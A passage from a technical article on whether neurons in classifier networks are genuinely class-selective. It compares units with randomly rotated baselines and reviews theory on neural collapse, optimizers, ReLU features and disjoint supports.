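A response of more than three standard deviations sounds like strong selectivity, but it is what an arbitrary unit in a 1,000-class layer would show. A unit that responds to one class and equally little to all the others has its favourite √(K−1) standard deviations above its mean. That is 3 for ten classes and 31.6 for 1,000. (These two figures use the standard deviation of the unit's own responses. On that scale, the chance figure for ten classes rises slightly, to 1.67.)

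Some units will look much more selective than average by chance. With ten classes, a unit's top class leads the runner-up by 0.54 standard deviations on average, but the lead is more than 2 standard deviations in about 1.1 percent of units, or about six units in a layer of 512. About 51 of the 512 would have cats as their top class, and an investigator who showed only the most selective of them could make a randomly oriented layer appear to have a cat neuron.

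The class directions are much less ambiguous. If the frame is randomly oriented, each class direction is a random vector of length 1 in p dimensions. The survey *Eigenvectors of random matrices* contains what we need to find its participation ratio. There O'Rourke, Vu and Wang (2016), in *Eigenvectors of random matrices*, give the distribution of the squared length that falls on any subset of the coordinates. For a single coordinate, u_i² has mean 1/p and variance 2(p−1)/(p²(p+2)). The mean of u_i⁴ is the variance plus the square of the mean:

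2(p−1)/(p²(p+2)) + 1/p² = 3/(p(p+2))

Adding this up over p units gives 3/(p+2), so the participation ratio is about (p+2)/3, or about 171 for 512 units. This agrees with Benigni and colleagues' proof that p times the sum of the fourth powers tends to 3 as p grows.

The answer is a third of the units rather than all of them because Gaussian draws are uneven. O'Rourke and colleagues calculate that the largest quarter of the coordinates accounts for about 72 percent of the squared length. No single unit dominates, though. The largest of 512 coordinates typically accounts for around 2 percent, compared with 90 percent for a class's own unit in the standard ten-class orientation.

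### The rotated baseline

A claim that a layer has selective units therefore needs a comparison with the same layer after a random rotation. To make this comparison, researchers multiply the layer's recorded features by a random rotation matrix, compute the chosen measure for each new axis, and repeat with fresh rotations. If the original units score no higher than the rotated axes, their selectivity is no greater than the geometry would give arbitrary directions.

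Khosla and Williams used this control when they compared networks. They also rotated the axes by increasing amounts, and the match between networks with different random starting weights declined gradually.

A correlation between units can look less impressive when compared with its control. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) ran 627 sentences through pairs of language models and matched each unit in one model to the most similar unit in the other. On sentences held back from the matching, the average correlation between matched units was 0.27, and after a random rotation it was still 0.25. The correlation was higher without the rotation in all 12 pairs, so the units do have some special status. But randomly chosen axes accounted for most of the score, so the 0.27 alone doesn't show that the models had learned many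 of the same units.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, used untrained networks as a control. They looked for units that recur across trained models and found very few in untrained ones, which is good evidence that training produces the recurring units. But an untrained network differs in both its units and its geometry, whereas a rotation preserves the geometry, so the comparison with untrained networks cannot separate the two.

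Rotating the recorded features avoids having to assume a distribution for the unit's responses. If a distribution is assumed instead, the result can depend on which one. You et al. calculate that their absolute-value index averages 1/3 if the responses are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. Their ordinary networks scored 0.43 and 0.47 on test images, which they interpret as some selectivity for distance. But if the responses to their 64 distance ranges were centred Gaussian draws, the index would average about 0.54, and both networks would score below chance. The Gaussian assumption may be no better for these networks, since real responses need not be centred and neighbouring distances probably produce similar responses.

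A rotated ReLU layer has negative values, so the original selectivity index and class consistency no longer make sense for it. Comparing the original and rotated layers requires a measure that works on both, such as maximum informedness or the favourite class's lead in standard deviations. In a layer very close to collapse, the lead is the better choice because almost every unit has an informedness near 1 both before and after the rotation.

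### Selectivity and information

It is tempting to treat an unselective unit as one that carries little information about the class. Under exact collapse the opposite is true.

In a randomly oriented frame, the probability that a unit has exactly the same value for two classes is zero, so a generic unit has K distinct values, one per class. With a table of those values, you can identify the class of every training example from that unit alone. For ten equally common classes, the unit gives log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, which is all the information there is about the class.

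A perfectly selective unit has only two values, one for cats and one for everything else. When it is off, nine classes remain possible. The information it carries is

−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 = 0.47 bits

With 1,000 equally likely classes, a unit that has a different activation for each class carries 9.97 bits of information about the class, while a unit that responds to only one class carries 0.011 bits. Even in the four-class examples, each of the three active Hadamard units carries 1 bit, more than the cat neuron's 0.81.

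Morcos and colleagues note that a unit with a little information about every class would have a low selectivity index, and they repeated their analyses with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class. The two measures can move in opposite directions. Training their networks with batch normalization, which standardises each unit's activations, lowered selectivity and raised mutual information.

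Selectivity depends on how a unit's values for different classes are arranged. If a unit is selective for cats, a single threshold separates cats from every other class. In a generic unit, the value for cats could lie between the values for trucks and dogs. Picking out the cats would then take two thresholds, one between trucks and cats and the other between cats and dogs.

### Small gaps and noise

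The generic unit's advantage depends on being able to tell K values apart. This is harder in real networks, because the values are close together and the examples of a class scatter around their mean.

To see the effect, suppose that ten classes are equally common and that each unit has Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ around its class means. The best guess from one unit is the class with the nearest value. If the distinct values, in order, have gaps g_1, g_2 and so on between them, the share of examples that this rule sorts correctly is

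(1/K) × [1 + Σ (2Φ(g_i/2σ) − 1)]

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Each gap contributes almost 1 if it is much wider than the noise and almost nothing if it is much narrower.

The generic unit here has one value per class, given by the average positions of ten ordered Gaussian draws, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1: ±0.14, ±0.42, ±0.74, ±1.13 and ±1.73. A selective unit with the same standard deviation has a value of 3 for its own class and −0.33 for each of the other nine. The table gives the noise as a fraction of that standard deviation.

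| Noise | Generic unit: sorted correctly | Selective unit: sorted correctly | Generic unit: informedness | Selective unit: informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 92% | 20% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 59% | 20% | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 37% | 20% | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 24% | 19% | 0.59 | 0.90 |

The selective unit starts at 20 percent accuracy because it identifies its own class and leaves a one-in-nine guess for the rest. Its accuracy barely drops until the noise is large, because its one gap is 3.33 standard deviations wide. The generic unit has nine gaps, most of them around 0.3 standard deviations, and has lost nearly all of its advantage by the last row. At a noise level of 0.5, it is already clearly worse at detecting its favourite class.

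These figures overstate how well a generic unit sorts examples by class, because real draws are less evenly spaced than their averages. The closest two of ten Gaussian draws are on average only about 0.04 standard deviations apart. The problem is much worse with more classes. With a thousand, the values span only about 6.5 standard deviations, and noise of 0.1 is enough to bring the share of correctly sorted examples below 3 percent.

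The table also gives both units the same signal strength. In a wide layer, a random orientation spreads each class over many units, so every unit's class responses are small. If the class means have length 1, a generic unit's responses have a standard deviation of about 1/√p, compared with 1/√K for a selective unit in the standard orientation. With p = 512 units and K = 10 classes, the generic unit's signal is about seven times weaker.

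Suppose every unit in this layer has the same amount of independent noise and the usual measure of NC1 is 0.05. The noise is then about 1.8 times the generic unit's standard deviation but only a quarter of the selective unit's. The generic unit classifies 18 percent of examples correctly and carries at most 0.2 bits, so it does worse than the selective unit on both measures, even though the layer is close to collapse.

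The result is different if the scatter lies only in the directions that separate the class means. A generic unit's axis is nearly perpendicular to all of those directions, so it picks up little of either the noise or the signal. At the same NC1 value, the noise is then about a quarter of the standard deviation for both kinds of unit, and the generic unit still classifies about 60 percent of examples correctly. NC1 cannot distinguish these two cases because it ignores scatter outside the span of the centred class means.

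## When a rotated network is an equally good trained network

A random orientation is a fair baseline for judging units, but a trained network's features may not be randomly oriented. A rotated layer is an equally good alternative only if the network can produce the rotated features and training does not favor the original ones. Whether these conditions hold depends mostly on what comes just before the classifier and on how the network is trained.

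### A linear feature layer

Suppose the last-layer features are h = Ag(x), where g(x) is the output of the earlier layers and A is a matrix of trained weights. The class scores are then WAg(x) + b. Replacing A with RA rotates the features, and replacing W with WRᵀ cancels that rotation, so the scores stay the same for every input, and so does any loss that depends only on them. The usual weight penalty, the sum of the squared weights, does not change either, because a rotation preserves the length of every column of A and every row of W.

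Gradient descent also treats the two networks alike. Let D_A and D_W be the gradients of the loss with respect to A and W. By the chain rule, the gradients in the rotated network are RD_A and D_WRᵀ. A step of size η therefore takes its feature weights to

RA − ηRD_A = R(A − ηD_A)

which is the rotated version of the original network's next A. The same goes for W. The error signal reaches the earlier layers through the product WA, so those layers receive identical updates in both networks. If both networks see the same examples in the same order, the second remains a rotated copy of the first throughout training. Momentum, which makes each step a weighted sum of past gradients, preserves this relationship because every past gradient has the same rotation. So does the squared penalty, whose gradient is proportional to the weights themselves.

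Singh (2026) proves in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that a rotated network is an equally good trained network for any loss that depends on two weight matrices only through their product. The proof also covers the optimizers Muon and Shampoo, which rescale whole gradient matrices rather than single entries.

With such an optimizer, the orientation depends on the starting weights. If these are independent draws from one Gaussian distribution, the probability of a starting matrix depends only on the sum of its squared entries, so A and RA are equally likely. Every orientation of the trained frame is then equally likely, and cat neurons in this kind of network should be no more common than in the random baseline. Drawing the weights uniformly from an interval, another common choice, is not exactly rotation-invariant.

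### The unconstrained features model

Theorists often study neural collapse in a simplified model that Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020) proposed in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*. The model omits the earlier layers, and training adjusts each example's feature vector freely, along with the classifier. The justification is that a large enough network can map its training examples to almost any set of feature vectors.

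Zhu and colleagues analysed this model with cross-entropy loss and squared penalties on the features, weights and biases. They proved that when the layer has at least as many units as there are classes, every global minimum is a simplex ETF, and its orientation is arbitrary. If the layer has more units than classes, there are no other local minima, and at any other point where the gradient is zero, moving in some direction lowers the loss. The global minima therefore form a continuous family related by rotation, all with the same loss.

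The equations of Mixon and colleagues, who used squared-error loss, show how training settles on a member of this family. They study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. In their experiments, gradient descent from a small random start stayed close to a set of points where the classifier obeys

dW/dt = √N W − WWᵀW

with N examples per class. Any matrix W is a sum of terms that each combine a pattern over the classes, a direction in activation space and a strength (this is its singular value decomposition). Under this equation, only the strengths change. Each one that starts above zero approaches N^(1/4), so training makes the strengths equal without turning the directions. The frame keeps the orientation that the random start gave it.

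Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Diagonalizing the Softmax*, prove a related result for cross-entropy loss when the number of classes is a power of two. They build a special set of starting weights from a Hadamard matrix and a freely chosen rotation R. Gradient flow from these weights converges to neural collapse, and R stays fixed throughout.

With four classes and four units, one choice of R leads to the Hadamard orientation in the earlier table, apart from the order of the units. Another leads to the standard orientation. The two training runs have exactly the same loss throughout, but the standard orientation has a selective unit for each class and the Hadamard orientation has none.

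### An activation function before the classifier

The unconstrained features model allows negative features, but many classifiers apply a ReLU just before the last layer. The features are then h = ReLU(Ag(x)), and the rotated network would need new weights A′ such that

ReLU(A′g(x)) = R · ReLU(Ag(x))

The left side is never negative, so R must keep every feature vector non-negative. If the features can take any non-negative values, only permutations do this. Column i of R is what R produces from a vector in which only unit i is active, so every column must be non-negative. The columns are also perpendicular, and two non-negative vectors are perpendicular only if no position is positive in both. With p columns and p positions, each column must have exactly one nonzero entry. R therefore only reorders the units, so a neuron selective for cats is still selective for cats.

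In a ReLU network, we can also multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing the scores. Unlike a rotation, using different factors for different units generally changes the angles between the class means, so it does not produce another copy of the same frame.

Other orientations remain possible without the general symmetry. A fully collapsed network produces only K feature vectors on its training data, and many rotations keep K given vectors non-negative. For example, adding 0.577 to the responses of the three active Hadamard units makes each response either 1.155 or 0, which a ReLU can output. Sufficiently flexible earlier layers could learn these values, although the added constant would increase a squared penalty on the features by an amount that depends on the orientation.

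*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* tests whether real networks can compensate for a rotation. The researchers took a convolutional network with 92 percent accuracy on CIFAR10 and applied a random rotation to one layer's values just before the activation function. They froze that layer, retrained all the later ones, and repeated the procedure on the next layer. The error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had kept random, untrained weights, whereas in a linear network the next layer could have undone each rotation.

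The unit axes clearly matter in this network, but the same study found no evidence that training leads to one particular set of units. The researchers matched units one-to-one between networks trained from different starting weights. In all but the narrowest networks, the matched units were less correlated than those of two untrained networks.

### Privileged bases

A basis is a set of axes for describing activations, and the usual one has one axis per unit. Researchers call a basis privileged if something about the network or its training makes those axes special. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) explain that without a privileged basis there is no reason to expect individual coordinates to mean anything in particular. A privileged basis makes it possible to explain class-selective units but does not guarantee them, because the features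 could favour the unit axes in a way unrelated to classes.

The best evidence that activation functions can privilege a basis comes from autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input after passing it through a middle layer. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) designed activation functions that act along chosen directions instead of the unit axes. In one network, a layer of 24 units had 48 such directions, and the trained features clustered around these directions or their opposites and showed no alignment with the unit axes. The layer had no activation function before it, so the clustering came from the learned weights rather than from the function squashing the features directly.

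A second study, *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (Bird, 2025), compared two versions of tanh, a function that compresses large values. The ordinary version compresses each coordinate separately, while the other compresses the vector's length and keeps its direction. Both give the same output for vectors along the unit axes, but only the ordinary version tended to produce clusters organised around those axes. A similar comparison of ReLU variants gave the same pattern.

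These experiments show that activation functions can align features with axes, but they provide much less evidence about selectivity for a single class. Bird found a few units in a CIFAR10 autoencoder that appeared to respond to recognisable things. One was strongly negative for ships and aeroplanes and positive for frogs, horses and several other classes, which Bird interprets as a response to the type of scene. Another separated vehicles from cats and dogs. Both units grouped several classes together, and Bird picked them by hand.

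Bird also speculates that neural collapse itself could result from the way classifiers represent labels, with one output per class. This representation gives special axes to the K scores. But if the feature layer is linear, W can cancel any rotation of the features and leave the scores unchanged. Labelling the outputs "cat" and "dog" therefore does not favour a cat unit or a dog unit in the layer before.

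### Adam and the unit axes

Adam, one of the most common optimizers, divides each weight's update by a running measure of the size of that weight's gradients. This makes its steps depend on the axes. On the first step, every weight moves by about the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient. Suppose two weights have gradients of 3 and 1. Adam changes both equally, so its step is at 45 degrees to the first axis. If we rotate the problem by 45 degrees, the gradients become 1.41 and 2.83, and Adam's step is still at 45 degrees. If the step had rotated with the problem, it would be at 90 degrees.

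Singh shows that Adam treats two networks alike if they differ only in the order and signs of their coordinates, but not if they differ by a general rotation. To test this, he trained pairs of small transformers on modular addition. Both networks in a pair initially computed the same function, but certain weight matrices in one were rotated relative to the other. After one step of Adam, their outputs differed about 10,000 times as much as those of a control pair with a tiny perturbation. By the end of training, the products of those matrices, which a rotation leaves unchanged, differed by 56 percent. With gradient descent, the rotated pairs differed no more than the controls.

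The data's orientation relative to the axes can also affect what Adam learns. DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, rotated the data in a two-class problem by small angles. For almost all angles, the adaptive method learned a linear classifier further from the best possible boundary than the one gradient descent learned.

In language models, Adam has a visible effect on individual units. Elhage and colleagues studied the residual stream, the vector of activations that each layer reads from and adds to, in a transformer with 200 million parameters. The layers read from and add to this vector through linear maps, so the architecture gives its coordinates almost no special role. Yet 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer took extreme values.

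The researchers measured this with kurtosis, which is 3 for Gaussian values and higher when a few values are extreme. For an activation vector whose entries average zero, kurtosis is the number of units divided by the participation ratio, so a random direction has a kurtosis of about 3. The trained model's kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they rotated the recorded activations.

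They then looked for the cause. Layer normalization treats the axes slightly differently, but replacing it with a version that treats all directions alike did not remove the extreme values. Tests with rotated models also made rounding errors an unlikely explanation. This left the Adam optimizer as the most likely remaining cause. Caples and Neuhaus tested it in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* by training the same 12-million-parameter model twice. With Adam, the model's kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the Gaussian value. With gradient descent and momentum, it stayed at about the Gaussian value, although training took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

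This is convincing evidence that Adam can break the symmetry, but extreme coordinates are not necessarily selective. A unit with a very large activation for every input would also raise the kurtosis, but its class responses would be close to zero because centring removes what the classes have in common.

Collapse measures also do not show whether the optimizer favoured the axes. Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on MNIST and CIFAR10 with stochastic gradient descent, Adam and L-BFGS, which also estimates the loss's curvature. All three led to neural collapse.

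### Penalties, dropout and normalization

Some training methods treat the unit axes differently from other directions by design. An L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares, so rotation changes its size. Dropout also depends on the unit axes, because it switches off randomly chosen units at each training step.

An example with four classes and a layer of twelve units, with centred class means of length 1, shows what these methods favour. Under NC3, the classifier weights W are proportional to the centred class means, so the same comparison applies to penalties on W. Let a unit's share be the sum of its squared class responses. For squared-error loss, dropout adds an average penalty equal to a constant times the sum, over units, of the unit's mean squared activation times the sum of its squared outgoing weights. If every unit's overall average activation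 is zero, this penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared shares.

| Orientation | Squared penalty | L1 penalty | Dropout cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per class, eight silent | 4 | 6.93 | 4.00 |
| Three Hadamard units, nine silent | 4 | 6.93 | 5.33 |
| Classes split off one at a time, nine silent | 4 | 5.52 | 5.33 |
| Three units per class | 4 | 12.00 | 1.33 |
| Four copies of each Hadamard unit | 4 | 13.86 | 1.33 |

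The values leave out constant factors, so they can only be compared within a column. In the third orientation, unit 1 separates cats from everything else, unit 2 separates dogs from cars and trucks, and unit 3 separates cars from trucks. All five orientations satisfy NC2 exactly.

The L1 penalty favours concentrating the classes on a few units, but it does not favour one unit per class. The first two orientations have the same penalty, even though only the first has selective units. The third has a lower penalty than either, and no unit in it responds most strongly to trucks. These figures compare finished frames of a fixed size. They do not predict exactly what training would produce, because an L1 penalty during training could also pull the class means away from a simplex ETF.

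Dropout instead favours sharing the response evenly among all the units, which both selective and non-selective units can do. An arrangement with three selective units per class has the same dropout penalty as one with four copies of each Hadamard unit, none of which is selective. In this calculation, dropout breaks the rotational symmetry without favouring selectivity.

Similarly, if batch normalization is the last step before the classifier and has no learned scale, every unit must vary by the same amount. This excludes silent units, and therefore the first three orientations in the table, but allows the other two. A learned scale for each unit would relax this constraint. In the networks of Morcos and colleagues, batch normalization lowered selectivity.

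## How non-negative features can tie classes to units

The most serious objection to the rotation argument is that a ReLU just before the classifier rules out most rotations of the last-layer features, because they would produce negative values. If the class means of a ReLU layer are at right angles to one another before centring, every active unit responds to exactly one class.

### Perpendicular class means

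The inner product of two class means is a sum with one term per unit. Each term is the unit's mean activation for one class times its mean activation for the other. In a ReLU layer no term can be negative, so the two class means are perpendicular only if every term is zero. Each unit's mean activation must then be zero for at least one of the two classes. Hong and Ling (2024), in *Beyond Unconstrained Features*, state that if K non-negative class means are all perpendicular to one another, each unit has a nonzero mean activation for at most one of the K classes. Such class means have disjoint supports.

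This does not require full collapse. An average of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are zero, so a unit with a mean of zero for dogs outputs zero for every dog in the training set. Each active unit therefore has a selectivity index and a class consistency of 1, however much its activation varies within its own class.

The conclusion needs both right angles and non-negative values. Rotating perpendicular class means gives another set of perpendicular class means, so right angles alone do not fix the orientation. In the Hadamard orientation, for example, the fourth unit has zero activation for every class. If we add 0.577 to that activation for every class, the inner product between any two class means rises from −1/3 to 0. The four class means are then perpendicular, but each has nonzero values at all four units. This is possible because negative values at the other three units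 let the terms in each inner product cancel.

Neural collapse does not require the class means to be perpendicular either, because NC2 concerns only the centred class means. Tirer and Bruna (2022) show in *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse* that perpendicular class means of equal length (an orthogonal frame) always form a simplex ETF when centred. But many other sets of class means do too, and some of them are non-negative without being perpendicular.

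### The smallest possible global mean

The size of the global mean determines how close non-negative class means are to being perpendicular. Suppose that the centred class means m_k have length r and form a simplex ETF. Since μ_k = μ_G + m_k, the inner product of two different class means is

μ_j · μ_k = ‖μ_G‖² + μ_G · (m_j + m_k) − r²/(K−1)

Now average this over all pairs of classes. The middle term disappears because the centred class means sum to zero, which leaves

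average of μ_j · μ_k = ‖μ_G‖² − r²/(K−1)

With non-negative features the left side cannot be below zero, so

‖μ_G‖² ≥ r²/(K−1)

The two sides are equal only if the average inner product is zero. Since no inner product is negative, all of them must then be zero, so the supports are disjoint. The global mean of a collapsed ReLU layer is therefore as small as possible exactly when every active unit responds to only one class.

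This could lead training to favor selective units. In a fully collapsed layer with balanced classes, the average squared length of the features is ‖μ_G‖² + r². For a given r, a penalty on squared feature length therefore increases with the size of the global mean and is lowest when the supports are disjoint. This holds even if the classifier has biases that cancel the mean's effect on the loss itself.

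In the unconstrained features model, where features can be negative and the global mean can be zero, the same penalty was equal for all orientations. When features must be non-negative, each unit needs an offset at least as large in magnitude as its most negative class response. These offsets add to the penalty, and their sizes depend on the orientation.

### Hadamard units with an offset

A collapsed ReLU layer can satisfy the bound without having selective units, because its global mean can be larger than the minimum. This happens, for example, when we add 0.577 to the three varying units of the Hadamard orientation. The table compares the resulting class means with those of the standard orientation and the perpendicular Hadamard arrangement described above. Each list shows units 1 to 4, and r is 1 throughout.

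| Arrangement | Cat | Dog | Car | Truck | Squared global mean | Average squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 0.289 added to every unit | (1.155, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1.155, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1.155, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1.155) | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| Hadamard, 0.577 added to units 1 to 3 | (1.155, 1.155, 1.155, 0) | (1.155, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1.155, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1.155, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| Hadamard, 0.577 added to unit 4 | (0.577, 0.577, 0.577, 0.577) | (0.577, −0.577, −0.577, 0.577) | (−0.577, 0.577, −0.577, 0.577) | (−0.577, −0.577, 0.577, 0.577) | 1/3 | 4/3 |

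All three arrangements satisfy NC2 exactly, because centring removes the offsets. A ReLU could produce the values in the first two rows but not those in the last.

In the middle row, each active unit still responds equally to cats and one other class, so you can recognise a cat only from all three units being on together. Each has a selectivity index and a class consistency of 0.5. The squared global mean is 1, three times the minimum of 1/3.

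This arrangement depends on the classifier having biases. If the rows of W equal the centred class means, as NC3 requires up to scale, a dog image scores 0.667 for both "dog" and "cat". A bias of −1 for "cat" and +0.333 for each of the other classes breaks the tie. The standard arrangement needs no biases, because its global mean is perpendicular to every centred class mean and adds nothing to any score.

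The offset Hadamard arrangement also needs only three units for four classes, while disjoint supports need at least K units for K classes because no two classes can share a unit.

### How much the offset costs

For many other arrangements, it is easy to work out how much the features must grow. Suppose that each unit has the same activation a for s of the K classes and is silent for the rest. Its overall average is as/K, so it contributes a²s²/K² to the squared global mean. The variance of its class means is a²s(K−s)/K², which is its contribution to r². The ratio of the two contributions is s/(K−s). If every active unit serves s classes, then

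‖μ_G‖² = r² × s/(K−s)

and the average squared feature length is r² × K/(K−s).

For ten classes, a layer with one unit for every possible group of s classes satisfies NC2 exactly, since all pairs of classes share the same number of units. The results are:

| Classes per unit | Units needed | Cosine between class means before centring | Average squared length (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 1.11 |
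| 2 | 45 | 0.11 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.44 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.89 | 10.00 |

A unit that is silent for one class and active for the other nine therefore incurs a very large penalty, even though it detects its silent class as well as the units in the top row detect their active class. In the centred geometry, by contrast, flipping a unit's sign has no effect.

Randomly oriented frames fall between the last two rows. If we raise each unit's responses in a random ten-class frame just enough to avoid negative values, each unit has zero response to one class and varying positive responses to the others. Under the Gaussian approximation for a unit's class responses, the average squared length is about 3.9, or 3.5 times the minimum. A feature penalty would strongly disfavour such a layer.

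But the penalty is only slightly lower for single-class units than for units that serve a few classes, and the difference shrinks as the number of classes grows. With 1,000 classes, going from one class per unit to five increases the average squared length by only 0.4 percent. In practice, a difference this small might not outweigh other influences on training, such as similarities between classes that make it easier for earlier layers to give them a shared unit.

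### Theorems with free features

Several papers prove that the preference for disjoint supports holds when training can also change the lengths and angles of the class means. They use versions of the unconstrained features model in which the classifier has no bias terms.

Tirer and Bruna add a layer to the model, so that the free features pass through a weight matrix and a ReLU before they reach the classifier. Training minimises squared error plus squared penalties on the free features and both weight matrices. They prove that at any global minimum, the features after the ReLU form a non-negative orthogonal frame if the layer has more units than there are classes and the ReLU does not change the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix of activations. They did not prove that the second condition always holds, but it held in every numerical experiment they ran.

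The right angles in this result come from the training targets, not the ReLU. The network is trained to output a one for the correct class and a zero for every other class, so the target outputs for different classes are perpendicular. Tirer and Bruna also find an orthogonal frame when the free features can be negative, using squared error and no biases. When they allow biases without a penalty, the class means instead form a simplex ETF with a global mean of zero.

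*The role of class encoding in neural collapse* (Massion, Makhlouf and Massart, 2026) describes the range between these two cases. The class means form a simplex ETF until the penalty on the biases passes a certain strength, then move gradually towards an orthogonal frame as the penalty grows. The features in this model can be negative, so all of these frames, including the orthogonal one, can be rotated freely.

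With cross-entropy loss, non-negativity makes the class means perpendicular. Zhu and colleagues found a simplex ETF when cross-entropy features can take either sign. In *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model*, Dang, Tran and colleagues (2024) prove that every global minimum has perpendicular class means when the features are non-negative, the features and weights have squared penalties, and there are at least as many units as classes.

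Their result also covers classes with different numbers of examples. The class means then generally differ in length, so centring them no longer gives a simplex ETF, but they remain perpendicular and have disjoint supports. Disjoint supports therefore do not imply NC2, and the converse also fails.

A class with too few examples gets no active units at all. Dang and colleagues show that its mean is zero if its number of examples is at most

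N² × K/(K−1) × λ_W λ_H

where N is the total number of training examples and λ_W and λ_H are the strengths of the penalties on weights and features. This threshold was far below the smallest class in their own main experiment on CIFAR10. With 30,000 training images and their penalty settings, the formula gives between about one and ten examples, while the smallest classes had 1,000.

Hong and Ling prove a similar result for balanced classes. With either cross-entropy loss or squared error, the class means at the global minimum form a non-negative orthogonal frame, unless the penalties are so strong that all the features shrink to zero. The classifier's rows are proportional to the class means with squared error, and to the centred class means with cross-entropy.

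These theorems are good evidence that disjoint supports are the best solution when a penalty acts directly on the features. Most training uses weight decay instead, which penalises the weights that produce the features. Hong and Ling chose the feature penalty because it is easier to analyse, and they left weight decay for later work. None of these results shows that gradient descent reaches the global minimum in a real ReLU network.

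### Whether a network can produce these features

The earlier layers also have to be capable of producing disjoint supports. Hong and Ling answer this for small networks. In a two-layer network without biases, the features are the ReLU of a linear function of the input. To collapse exactly, the network needs a set of input weights β_k for each class such that

- β_k · x = 1 for every training example x of class k
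- β_k · x ≤ 0 for every training example of any other class

A unit with these weights has an activation of 1 for its own class and 0 for all the others. If any class lacks such weights, exact collapse is impossible no matter how many units the layer has.

The first condition imposes one equation per example, so it is hard to satisfy when a class has more examples than the input has dimensions. MNIST, for example, has about 6,000 training images of each handwritten digit, and each image has 784 pixels. Exact collapse in a two-layer network would require some weighted sum of the 784 pixel values to be the same for all 6,000 images of a digit, which is extremely unlikely. But exact collapse is always possible if the training examples are linearly independent, which requires at least as many input dimensions as examples.

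Adding a layer removes most of this difficulty. Hong and Ling prove that a three-layer network can collapse exactly on almost any dataset if its first layer is wide enough. The required width grows slightly faster than the number of training examples and also depends on how similar the examples are. The first layer has random weights in the proof and serves only to make the examples linearly independent. The result supports the use of free features as a model of deep networks, but it covers only the training examples.

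A unit that is perfectly selective on the training set, on for every example of its own class and off for every other example, can still make mistakes on new inputs. Hong and Ling calculate the error of such a unit for two classes whose inputs scatter around opposite centres μ and −μ. If the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction, the unit responds wrongly to at least a share Φ(−‖μ‖/σ) of new inputs. This lower bound is about 16 percent when σ equals ‖μ‖.

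### How training can produce selective units

In *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025) prove that training can lead to disjoint supports. They study gradient flow on a two-layer ReLU network with real inputs instead of free features. Their loss does not penalize features or weights, so the preference for selective units must come from training.

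The result requires orthogonally separable data, meaning that any two inputs of the same class have a positive inner product and any two inputs of different classes have a negative one. The starting weights must also be very small, and each unit's input weight vector must have the same length as its output weight vector.

Training then has two phases. In the first, while the weights are small, the network's outputs are close to zero and hardly affect the gradient, so each unit develops independently of the others. Suppose a unit's output weights favour cats. Cat images that activate the unit pull its input weights towards them, and images of other classes that activate it push its input weights away. Unless the unit becomes inactive for every input, its input weights end up pointing close to the average cat image. Inputs of other classes have a negative inner product with that average, so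 the ReLU sets the unit's activation for them to zero.

The units now divide into one group per class, plus any that are silent for the whole training set. In the second phase, an example affects only the group that responds to its class. Each group therefore trains as if it were a separate linear network, and the weights in a group converge to a common direction. At the end of training, unit i in the cat group responds to a cat image x with an activation proportional to

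g_i × (u · x)

where u is a direction in input space that the whole group shares and g_i is the unit's own non-negative weight. For other classes its activation is zero.

The cats' features all lie along one line from the origin, but this falls slightly short of neural collapse because u · x can differ between cats, so their features do not have to shrink to a single point. The class means can also have unequal lengths. Selectivity is exact in this theorem even when NC1 and NC2 are only approximate, which is further evidence that selectivity has a separate cause.

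With two classes, the additional requirements on the starting weights are mild, and random weights meet them with high probability. With more than two classes, Min and colleagues need much stronger assumptions. Every unit must start out near one class, which means, among other things, that the cosine between its output weights and the ideal output weights for that class must be at least 1 − 1/(2(K−1)). For three classes this minimum is 0.75. A random vector of three output weights has a 3/8 chance of meeting it for some class, so fifty random units would almost never all meet it.

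When there are more than two classes, the theorem also requires them to be more clearly separated. For three classes whose inputs all have the same length, the condition implies that any two inputs of the same class have a cosine above about 0.82. This condition would be hard for real photographs to meet.

The multi-class theorem therefore assumes part of its conclusion, since each unit favours one class at the start. It does prove that training turns this initial preference into complete selectivity. Min and colleagues believe the stricter separation condition is unnecessary in practice. They suggest satisfying the condition on starting weights by setting each unit's weights from a randomly chosen training example and its label.

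Min and colleagues tested the theory on MNIST images of the digits 0, 1 and 2. Raw pixel values are never negative, so two images cannot have a negative inner product. They therefore subtracted the average image, after which most pairs of the same digit were positively correlated and most pairs of different digits were negatively correlated. They trained a network with 50 hidden units from small random weights, without requiring the weights to satisfy the balance condition or start near a class.

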